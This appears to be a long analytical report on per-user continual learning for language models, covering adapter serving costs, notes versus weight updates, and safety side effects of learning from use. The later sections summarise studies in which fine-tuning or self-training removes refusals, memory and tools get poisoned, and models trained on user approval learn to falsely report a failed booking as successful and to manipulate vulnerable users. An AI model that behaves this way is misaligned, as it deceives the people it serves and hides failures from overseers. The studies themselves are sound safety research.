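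*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that deals with the shortage of GPU memory by moving adapters between machines according to demand. It reports needing up to 50% fewer GPUs. The system takes advantage of a few adapters receiving most of the requests, so the saving would probably be smaller if each adapter had one user.

Chen and colleagues found that when a mixture-of-experts model's GPUs could hold only a small share of 256 adapters, some requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token. They put the adapters on separate GPUs shared by several copies of the base model. Their system handled about three times as many requests as earlier ones while meeting strict limits on delay.

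Smaller adapters help too. *Scute* (2026) describes a system for serving types of adapters that consist of only a few lists of trained numbers and take up a few megabytes per customer. With this system, one workstation GPU served 1,024 customers at 1.5 times the request rate it could sustain after the same adapters were converted to LoRA.

Customers can already buy this kind of service from Fireworks AI, which lets them run a fine-tuned model either on shared capacity, where they pay by the token, or on GPUs reserved for them. Its price list shows no separate token rate for fine-tuned models.

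### Training each variant and keeping its old versions

Current prices suggest that the cost of training wouldn't rule out giving each user a full copy of the model. According to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026), Fireworks charged $3.00 per million training tokens in July for a LoRA adapter on a model of 16 to 80 billion weights, and $6.00 for training all the weights. If a user produced 20,000 tokens of useful material a day, a nightly update would cost 6 cents for an adapter and 12 cents for all the weights.

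Larger models cost more to train. Kimi K3, the most expensive model Fireworks currently lists for per-token training, costs $32.55 per million tokens, or nearly $20 a month for the same user. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from, and Fireworks charges for those tokens too.

A provider that wants to be able to undo a bad update also has to save earlier versions. Thirty nightly copies of a 168 MB adapter take up 5 GB, while thirty copies of the full model take up 2.1 TB. Assuming a round price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the adapter copies costs 10 cents a month and storing the full copies costs $42. The provider could save copies less often, but rolling back would then erase more of what the model had learned from the user.

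Storing a model without running it is fairly cheap. Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost step. It still retires models from public use, because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number available.

### Moving variants to a new base model

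A provider of adapters faces an unavoidable cost each time it retires a base model, because an adapter is a set of corrections to one particular set of weights. If the next base model has a different width or number of layers, the old adapters won't fit. Even if they do fit, they were trained to correct the old model's weights.

OpenAI's retirement schedule shows how often this could happen. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shuts down on 14 January 2027, after 29 months. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as their base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it lists the notice date for GPT-4o as 14 October, three months before the shutdown.

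OpenAI is also withdrawing the service that customers would use to retrain, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. In an email quoted by Tessl, which sells tools for programmers, OpenAI told developers that newer base models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. If a new model can do from a short instruction what used to require fine-tuning, some variants may not be worth moving to it.

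For the others, a provider could train a new adapter on the user's saved conversations. A user who averages 20,000 tokens a day produces 7.3 million tokens a year. Training on all of them would cost about $22 per user at the $3.00 rate, or $22 million for a million users. Training on a well-chosen tenth would reduce the total to about $2 million. Either way, the provider has to keep the conversations, and some users and most law firms would prefer that it delete them.

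The provider could instead use distillation, which means training the new variant on the old one's answers. It wouldn't need the original conversations, but the new variant might learn the old one's mistakes. The provider could also postpone the move by keeping the old base model running, but it would then have to split its users between two models and run smaller batches on each.

### A service with one million variants

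Suppose a service has a million users, and 10,000 of them are receiving answers at any moment, an average of about 14 minutes a day per user. Every conversation is 8,000 tokens long. Eight H100s together hold 640 GB, enough for one shared 70 GB model and 377 users, each with a 168 MB adapter and 1.34 GB of KV cache. If each user has a full copy of the model instead, each active user needs a separate H100.

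| Illustrative cost | Full copy for each user | Rank-16 adapter for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for all current variants | 70,000 TB | 168 TB |
| H100s needed | 10,000 | 216 |
| GPU rental per user per month, at $8.00 an hour | $57.60 | $1.24 |
| Nightly training per user per month | $3.60 | $1.80 |

Without any adapters, the service would need 192 H100s. The calculation assumes full GPUs, steady demand and no time lost loading models. The measurements on vLLM suggest that running hundreds of different adapters at once could double the time per token. The adapter service might then need about 430 GPUs and cost $2.49 per user. A large provider would pay less than these list prices for hardware.

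GPU time therefore makes it too expensive to give ordinary users full copies. Someone whose assistant writes for eight hours a day would need $1,920 worth of GPU time a month, far above the average of $57.60. Full copies also cost more to store and train, but a provider could probably absorb both costs.

A full copy makes more sense for an organisation. If sixty employees of an insurer use the same variant at once, their requests can be batched together. A single user running dozens of agents on one project could also fill a batch. Filling one is harder with the largest models. DeepSeek's R1 has 670 GB of weights, according to *BOOST* (2026), so one private copy would occupy four of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, at $52 an hour from Fireworks. Few organisations have the roughly 2,000 simultaneous conversations that such a model needs to reach its lowest cost per token.

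None of the costs of adapters is prohibitive in this example, assuming an adapter can hold what the user wants to teach and excluding the cost of testing each variant. The strongest financial reasons for a provider to hesitate are the size of adapters for mixture-of-experts models and the need to retrain adapters for each new base model. At rank 64, a million adapters for the Qwen model would take up 6,180 TB, and a provider that replaced its base model every 16 months would have to retrain all of them each time.

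## Choosing where learning is stored: written memory or changed weights

Providers can afford an adapter for each user, but a page of notes costs almost nothing, and the large assistants already keep notes. A provider therefore needs a good reason to change a model's weights. Whether it has one depends on what people want an assistant to learn from them and how much of that a model can learn by reading notes.

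### Why people want a model that learns from them

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rated language models five out of ten on the short, self-contained language tasks he had given them. His main complaint, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was that they didn't get better over time as a person would, and that he had no way to give them high-level feedback. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting, and Patel found that rewriting a system prompt produced nothing close to that kind of learning.

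The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar complaint in *Guardian Angels* (2025). He regards an hour spent correcting a frozen model as wasted. He can add instructions, but each one takes up room in the text the model reads and may have side effects. If corrections lasted, a user whose assistant had 200 recurring faults would need to fix each one only once.

Much of what a user would teach a model is also specific to that user's situation. A receptionist at a veterinary clinic, for example, knows which supplier delivers late and what the senior partner means by "the usual". Public training data doesn't contain this, so a newer general model won't know it either.

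Branwen also wants the model to be loyal to its user. A company trains its assistant to suit all its customers and its own business, and he expects those interests to diverge from the user's. He proposes training a model on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it imitates that person's values and preferences. When the model is unsure what the person would want, it asks, then trains on the answer. He speculates that such a model would be harder to hijack. A general assistant serves whoever addresses it, so it may obey an instruction hidden in an email. A model that acts as one person would have no reason to send that person's passwords to a stranger.

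A model like this would hold extremely private data. Branwen points out that US law gives people little constitutional protection for records they hand to a company. But he doubts that most people want to run their own servers, so he suggests keeping the data on tamper-proof machines in data centres, where even the host can't read it. He thinks designers should plan for a price above $1,000 a month at first.

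The proposal is largely untested. Branwen planned a prototype for the summer of 2026, using about a gigabyte of his own writing, but the essay reports no results from it. The proposal also conflicts with labs' current controls, because he wants the model to be as rude or heretical as its owner and rejects company rules that would steer the owner's thinking.

He knew of no startup offering an acceptable version. Thinking Machines and Workshop Labs specialise in fine-tuning, but by his account they seem to focus on business uses, such as training on a firm's internal data. Trajectory, the retraining service, also sells to firms. One would expect the market to begin with firms, since a firm has more data than a person and can spread the cost over its staff.

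Few of these wishes require new weights. Private notes can hold the clinic's local knowledge, and a user can take the notes to another company. The reason to change weights is that a model doesn't learn some things from notes.

### Four ways to store a lesson

Suppose a translator uses an assistant to draft furniture catalogues and corrects every draft. With written memory, the system saves a note that one client says "couch" and never "sofa". With prompt optimisation, it tests different standing instructions on her past jobs and keeps those that bring its drafts closest to her corrected versions. The system could also train an adapter on pairs of drafts and corrections, or use the same pairs to change all the model's weights.

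| | Written memory | Prompt optimisation | Adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can learn | Facts, preferences and procedures that fit into words | General instructions that improve results on past tasks | Also style and skills that are hard to put into words | The same, with more capacity |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Can someone delete one item? | Yes, along with any copies | Yes, but other wording may preserve its effect | Only by retraining without it | Only by retraining without it |
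| How far can behaviour move? | As far as the model can and will follow text | The same | Further, and it can override the lab's training | Furthest |
| How easily can someone copy it? | Very easily, even to a different model | Easily, though another model may respond differently | Easily, but it needs the same base model | It is a large file, but works by itself |

Written memory can work better than changed weights for storing facts. Branwen cites research in which a model trained on the statement that A is B failed to learn that B is A. Models handle the same fact better when it is in the text they are given. Training on many paraphrases narrows the gap, but a note is still more reliable and cheaper for storing the client's preferred word. Notes are less effective for style, and Branwen says that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his writing doesn't get it to write like him.

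The clearest advantage of text is that it is easy to delete. If the translator loses the client, she can delete the note. An adapter has no separate entry for "couch" that she could delete, because training spreads each lesson over many numbers that also encode other lessons. To remove the lesson, the provider would have to roll back to an earlier adapter or train a new one on her saved records with that client left out.

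Notes are easy to copy, so a user can take hers to a competitor. But if a team of agents shares a file of notes, one agent's mistake can quickly reach the others.

### Improving the instructions instead of the weights

Prompt optimisation improves a model's system prompt without changing its weights. In one version, GEPA, the model attempts a set of tasks and a program scores its answers. A second language model, the optimiser, reads the tasks, answers and scores, then proposes a better system prompt. The cycle repeats with the best prompts so far.

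Biddulph and Carroll (2026) wanted to know whether a person could then read what the system had learned, including things nobody wanted it to learn. They built three settings in which the scoring rewarded bad behaviour. In one, simulated users brought the assistant mistaken or far-fetched ideas. The assistant's memory showed whether each user normally checked advice or trusted it blindly, and the assistant scored well if it agreed with users who trusted it blindly.

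In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, the prompt optimizer GEPA produced a prompt with instructions to check the model's memory of the user. The model was to treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction if he consulted doctors or lawyers, and to confirm it if he acted on advice without review. Models that learned the task through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were sorting users this way.

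Because the strategy was in plain English, another language model could edit it out. This generally reduced the bad behaviour and kept the useful instructions, but in a few cases leftover phrases still encouraged some of the bad behaviour.

The experiment also shows how much text alone can change a model's answers. With the same weights, the assistant would tell one user that a conspiracy was imaginary and another that it was real. An assistant that learns only through text therefore still needs supervision, although a supervisor can read what it has learned.

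In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning. If a model already behaves badly without instructions, the optimised prompt need not describe that behaviour. Other kinds of prompt optimisation can also produce strings that steer a model but mean nothing to a reader.

Other results look better. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), GEPA's developers reported that it scored up to 20 percentage points higher than a common form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. Using few attempts matters when a model learns from one person, because a translator may correct only a handful of drafts a day.

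### How well systems learn from text

Two studies from the summer of 2026 test how much AI systems gain from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave systems sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. Each sequence had a hidden structure that a system could discover only by working through the tasks.

In one sequence, a system answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names were obscure, and prices were in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system could make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scored higher for using fewer. A system that remembered the price formats could skip the queries needed to discover them again. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the system had learned was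 no longer correct.

To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every task:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (highest possible score − average score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system's gain was about that large. The table compares keeping the whole record of earlier tasks in the model's context with three ways of condensing it: notes that the model writes for itself, a memory program called Mem0 that extracts and retrieves facts, and a playbook of lessons called ACE.

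| Model | Whole record | Own notes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not reported | not reported |

Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the simplest method, keeping the whole record, beats dedicated memory systems. Mem0 tied with the whole record on GPT-5.4, Gemini did better with notes, and the margins of error are as wide as nine points either way. Still, condensing experience often lost something useful, and ACE cost more than three times as much per run as the whole record did on the same model. Systems also tended to keep early conclusions that feedback had shown to be wrong.

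So current systems learn much less from text than the tasks allow. The researchers tested no system that changes its weights, so it is still unknown whether one would do better. Their sequences also contained only tens of tasks, so most of the record could fit in the system's context window. A record of a year of someone's work would be too long, and the system would have to condense or search it.

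*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares storing learning in text with storing it in weights. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in four kinds of changing situation. The methods include GEPA, ACE, plain fine-tuning, and self-distillation, which trains on new examples while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers. They also include GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above average.

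When the model had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology, GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

The result was very different when individual facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones. Self-distillation lowered its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO produced smaller gains than GEPA but did little damage.

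In the third situation, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contained only a weak signal. After self-distillation on six years of reports, the model was right about 62% of the time on later years, compared with about 50% before training. With GEPA, ACE and GRPO, its predictions for later years got worse.

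Finally, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the small model's success from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful runs rather than its own experience. Both methods failed on most ten-step chains.

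These results suggest that text is better for storing specific things a person could write down, while weights are better at absorbing a weak pattern spread over many examples. They don't show which method works better for large models, which follow long instructions much better than an 8-billion-weight model does. GEPA's forgetting also came partly from each stage rewriting the same prompt. An assistant could instead keep its finance and biology instructions in separate files and open the right one.

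A model can accumulate skills through repeated training when a program can score its answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model's average score over ten tests rose from 61.6 to 69.9, and it improved on all ten.

Ordinary users seldom score a model's answers, but they do correct its drafts. The original form of self-distillation, described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), can learn from such demonstrations. The model first answers with an example in view, and is then trained to answer similarly without it. This takes about 2.5 times the computation of plain fine-tuning. It works well only if the model is already good at learning from examples in its prompt, so improving that ability helps both written memory and weight changes.

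### Whether the weights have to change

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing weights. By open-ended learning he means something like human history since 30,000 BC, in which people invented new fields and then built further fields on them. He finds it implausible that a model could hold centuries of new knowledge purely as text in its context window, because language models struggle with a large body of interconnected ideas if nothing similar appeared in their training. He doubts that language models can learn this way even if their weights change.

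Most jobs require far less. Thezvi predicted in February 2026 that written skills and context would solve the problem well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. He added that frequent model releases count against storing lessons in weights. The policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind after using Claude Opus 4.6. While planning a project, it read through his old files and found a data-processing problem from two months earlier that would have come up again, which is much the same thing a human engineer learns on the job.

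*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that reading may only recombine ideas a model already has, whereas changing its weights could let it form new ones. It also considers the possibility that a frozen model with good notes can do without human-like memory, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The essay describes an experiment with Hope, a Google design in which some parts of the model update their own weights while it reads. Models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. An ordinary model lost the first language when it learned the second, while a version that updated its weights at three different speeds kept nearly all of it. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights.

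Byrnes and those optimistic about written memory mostly address different questions. Byrnes's argument matters more for an AI meant to do research alone for years than for a translator's assistant, which doesn't have to found a new science. It would matter for the translator only if her work depended on large amounts of knowledge unlike anything in the model's training.

AI safety researchers' opinions on continual learning vary widely. In an informal survey with nine sets of published answers, all the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of 18 numerical questions. The highest and lowest answers to each of the three forecasting questions were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. One of the five gave 40%, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes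 that cost, reliability or security kept from wide use. Yet four of six respondents thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would be a continual learner.

The sample is tiny, and two people thought the survey's definition required weight changes, so respondents may not all have been forecasting the same thing. Better-known figures disagree just as much. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that fixing the shortcomings of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Two months later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that continual learning would probably be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

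### Learning inside the lab, frozen models outside

A lab could keep the learning in-house and release a tested, frozen checkpoint every few weeks, a middle option between a model that never learns and one that learns from every customer. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, forecasts that the leading model's weights will change daily by early 2027. Such a lab could still give its customers fixed weights and update them more often.

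*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that weight updates will first arrive in a similar form, because a provider can calculate one update offline and serve it to many people. A model could then know recent news without searching for it. The essay also suggests that companies might pay a provider to keep training a checkpoint on their code, documents and internal messages.

This arrangement works for the translator only alongside written memory. The lab might learn from its own staff that the model writes stiff German and fix that for everybody, but it wouldn't learn how she wants a catalogue to sound. Written memory could hold some of her preferences, and the rest would have to wait or go into an adapter.

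The arrangement also moves risk into the company, because employees would be working with the least tested version, which might have access to the lab's own code. OpenAI's rule that frontier models train without the live internet would limit what such a model could do while it learned.

Competition from open models, which firms can already retrain through services such as Trajectory, could push labs further. Branwen estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a firm gained more from a model that had spent a year learning its work than from that lead, it would have reason to choose the weaker open model. Nobody has yet shown that the year of learning is worth more, and it is less likely to be if a frozen model with good notes learns nearly as much.

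The labs might also run out of things their models can learn from in-house work. Their staff mostly do research, programming and office work, from which a model won't learn how a veterinary clinic handles the owner of a frightened dog. One survey respondent suggested that further progress might require deploying learning systems throughout society. A lab could buy such experience from partner firms or build simulations, but both would be slower than learning from millions of customers.

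Other factors favour continuing to store lessons as text. Developers are already building tools that read, share and edit written notes, and those tools would lose much of their value if lessons were stored in weights instead. Another person in the survey objected that a lab can't know what users will write and so can't control what a model learns from them.

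## How learning from use can change a model's behaviour

A user who corrects an assistant usually wants to change one thing, but the correction can change other things too, because the weights or notes behind the corrected answer also affect answers to other questions. Suppose pharmacy staff teach an assistant to answer questions about lethal doses, which pharmacists have good reason to ask. It then becomes more willing to discuss poisons with anyone. The staff also enjoy its jokes, and it starts putting jokes in letters to patients. Researchers have looked for side effects like these since at least 2023, mostly in experiments that lasted much less than a year.

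### Accidental change and deliberate steering

The pharmacists don't want to make their assistant worse, but another user might. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both deliberate and unintended damage soon after OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned that model and a small Llama 2 model from Meta, then gave each one 330 requests that the companies' rules forbid. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to undo its safety training cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless questions and answers also weakened both models' safety training, but less.

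People can also deliberately steer a model through its stored memory. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people corrupted an agent's memory just by interacting with it normally.

For a supervisor, the main difference between accidental and deliberate change is that someone can design a deliberate change to evade tests. If ordinary use has weakened a model's refusals, testing it on a broad sample of harmful requests will probably reveal the problem. But a person who steers a model on purpose can choose examples that look harmless, and Qi and colleagues found that training data with no openly toxic content could still remove a model's safeguards. The person can also teach the model to misbehave only after a particular cue, which testers are unlikely to include.

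Someone who corrupts a shared model harms its other users, while someone who corrupts a separate variant gets an assistant that is willing to help harm people outside the service.

### Weakened refusals

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on harmless data can make a model less safe. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else. Or training it to be more helpful may make it refuse harmful requests less often, since a refusal doesn't help the person who asked.

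Later work found that the choice of harmless examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by He and colleagues, in which harmless examples that resembled harmful ones degraded a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* itself investigates when teaching a model to answer harmless requests it at first refused also makes it answer harmful ones. The pharmacy's corrections would be much like this teaching, because people tend to correct an assistant when it refuses something reasonable. Ordinary users may therefore supply an unusually risky kind of harmless example.

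These studies trained models on examples that people had chosen, whereas *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that generate their own training examples. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them, runs the code to check its solutions and trains on the results. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training, using 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. They also gave the two coding models among them 160 requests for malicious software.

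| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Refusals to write malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | not reported |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | not reported |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. This may be because practice at solving programming tasks teaches a model to solve whatever programming task it receives. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two smaller models and tested them every ten steps, the models' safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

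These models had weak safeguards before the training, when they gave unsafe answers to between 30% and 36% of the HarmBench requests. The results are therefore weaker evidence about an assistant whose lab has trained it thoroughly to refuse.

The researchers also tried to repair the smaller general model with a short round of safety training afterwards. The model answered 64.0% of requests safely at first (256 requests), 59.5% after teaching itself (238) and 62.75% after the repair (251), so the repair recovered 13 of the 18 lost safe answers. With so few requests, some of these differences could be chance, although safety fell on all four models and on every test. A provider might give a learning assistant similar behaviour training every night, but the researchers gave this model only one round.

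SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and has about 7 billion weights, showed a larger change. It trains on tasks built around its own recent failures. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it complied. On a set of risky computer tasks, it completed the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before training and 55.3% after. On tasks with phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The rate fell in one category, tasks involving the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.

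### Regressions with fixed weights

One of the largest safety losses in *Your Agent May Misevolve* happened without any training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent practise fixing real software for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights. When it had access to these notes, its refusal rate on requests for malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

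The researchers suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. When they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. This instruction is easy to add, but the agent still did not refuse about a third of the requests.

Rearranging an agent's steps can have the same effect. In another experiment, a search program did this to improve an agent's scores on programming exercises. The best arrangement generated three solutions and picked one. It also lowered the agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious software from 36.3% to 5.6%, though the arrangement itself seems harmless. The selection step may have picked the most detailed solution, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless mock-up.

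Das and colleagues studied assistants that handle everyday personal business. They created 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, medical appointments, bank records and contacts, and gave an assistant a sequence of tasks. During the early tasks, the assistant could revise its instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched off this ability and tested the assistant on later tasks, alongside a copy that had never revised anything. The assistants ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

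In a typical failure, an assistant applied a sensible lesson too broadly. For example, an assistant might combine an email, a calendar entry and an insurance record to prepare for a doctor's appointment. If it made combining such sources a rule for all future tasks, it could later reveal insurance details to an employer. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, although it should have removed them by default.

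The assistants that had revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged copy would pass and the revised one would fail. Across all 3,435 versions of the tests that the search tried, the revised assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged copies 833 times (24%). These aren't failure rates for everyday use either, since the search kept rewriting tests to make failures more likely. Kimi K2.5 judged all the answers, including its own.

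Still, only the revised assistant failed on 514 versions, while only the unchanged one failed on 242, a difference far too large to be due to chance. By revising themselves, the assistants also raised the share of tasks they completed on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. A provider that banned such revisions would avoid some failures but lose much of the reason for letting assistants learn.

### A trained trait that spreads to unrelated behaviour

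The best-documented case of a trait spreading comes from commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained its models to adopt by rewarding playful answers. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. It scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the sets of training tasks that OpenAI checked.

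Responses using the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. But the other third appeared in responses to people who hadn't chosen that personality. During training, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

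OpenAI also found a feedback loop. Engineers had reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, so the training data came to include a habit that began as a side effect. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions.

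A personal variant could spread a habit in the same way, although the goblins were harmless and came from a lab's central training rather than from learning from individual users. If the pharmacy rewarded jokes only in messages between colleagues, the training could still make the assistant's letters to patients more flippant. OpenAI took months to trace a strange word that anyone could search for, and an assistant that learned every night would have gone through more than a hundred updates in that time. A slightly dismissive attitude to side effects would be much harder to find.

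A more serious trait can spread too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, and the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. Shao and colleagues point out that the researchers had deliberately assembled the insecure examples. A careless programmer who accepts an assistant's insecure suggestions would teach it some similar lessons, mixed with many good ones. Training on a set made up of insecure code doesn't show how many bad lessons in such a mixture it would take to cause wider misbehaviour.

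Cloud and colleagues (2025), cited in *Safety Offset Learning*, report that a model can even pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. This happened when a model trained on the output of another model with the same base model, but not when the base models differed. If a provider trained one variant of a base model on another variant's answers, it might therefore pass on habits that nobody could see in those answers.

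### New dangerous skills

A model could learn something from its users that its lab deliberately left out, such as a method of making a poison. There is less evidence about this than about refusals, because most of the experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model can refuse less often without gaining any new knowledge. For example, the 7-billion-weight coding model that stopped refusing to write malicious software may already have been able to write it.

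The closest result on how learning from use might change a model's abilities comes from deliberate fine-tuning. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaunismaa and colleagues in which training on a safeguarded model's answers brought out harmful abilities. Each answer had already passed the safeguards, so a provider couldn't rely on refusals alone to keep dangerous skills out of the training data.

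Agents can also acquire skills by writing tools, small programs that they save and reuse. Shao and colleagues gave eight leading models of the time 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a risk that the tool might not handle. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs, either because the tool had a weakness or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

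In another example, an agent wrote a program to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, but the program left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to work out who the patients were. The agent had learned a permitted skill that was useful for customer records, then applied it to records that needed more details removed.

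Agents were also poor at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open programs and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. An outsider can deliberately steer an assistant this way even when the user acts in good faith, because the assistant may carry the malicious code from task to task.

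### Lost skills

Learning can also make a model worse at work it used to do well. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems that a model could solve either by reasoning alone or by writing and running code. Using code took more resources but helped with hard problems. In each of five rounds, the model worked through easy problems, where reasoning alone was usually enough, and saw its rewards before trying hard ones. Its weights never changed; the record of earlier problems was part of the text it read.

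The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code when appropriate. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that favours above-average answers.

| Model | Use of code, before the rounds → round five | Accuracy on hard problems, before the rounds → round five |
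|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the ordinary Qwen model, but a short run of easy problems was enough to put them behind it. The final scores are only a rough guide, because accuracy varied a lot between rounds. The DPO version, for example, scored 43.3% in the second round and 52.2% in the third. The paper calls the change a loss of alignment, but in this test "alignment" meant a habit of using code, not honesty or refusing harmful requests.

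The equivalent in the pharmacy would be an assistant that answers routine questions from memory for weeks and then fails to check the drug database when asked about an unusual combination. Average satisfaction might stay high because most questions are routine.

A skill lost in this way should return if the user deletes the history, because the weights haven't changed. A weight update, however, may remove the skill from the model itself. Repeated training can add skills without removing older ones, but a provider has to test whether any were lost.

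### Learning to please the user

If a model trains on its users' approval, it can raise its score by doing better work or by making poor work look good. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the second is easier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test situations. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle.

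In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those plans. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

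In the drug setting, not all real users would reward encouragement, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer honest advice. The model still learned to manipulate the rest, even when they were only 2% of the total. It recognised them from descriptions of their character and earlier behaviour, and treated everyone else properly. An average rating or a random sample of conversations could easily miss this manipulation.

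The clues were stronger than they would usually be in real life, because the researchers had another model write backgrounds suggesting that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. But months of stored memory may give an assistant a lot of information about how easily a user gives in.

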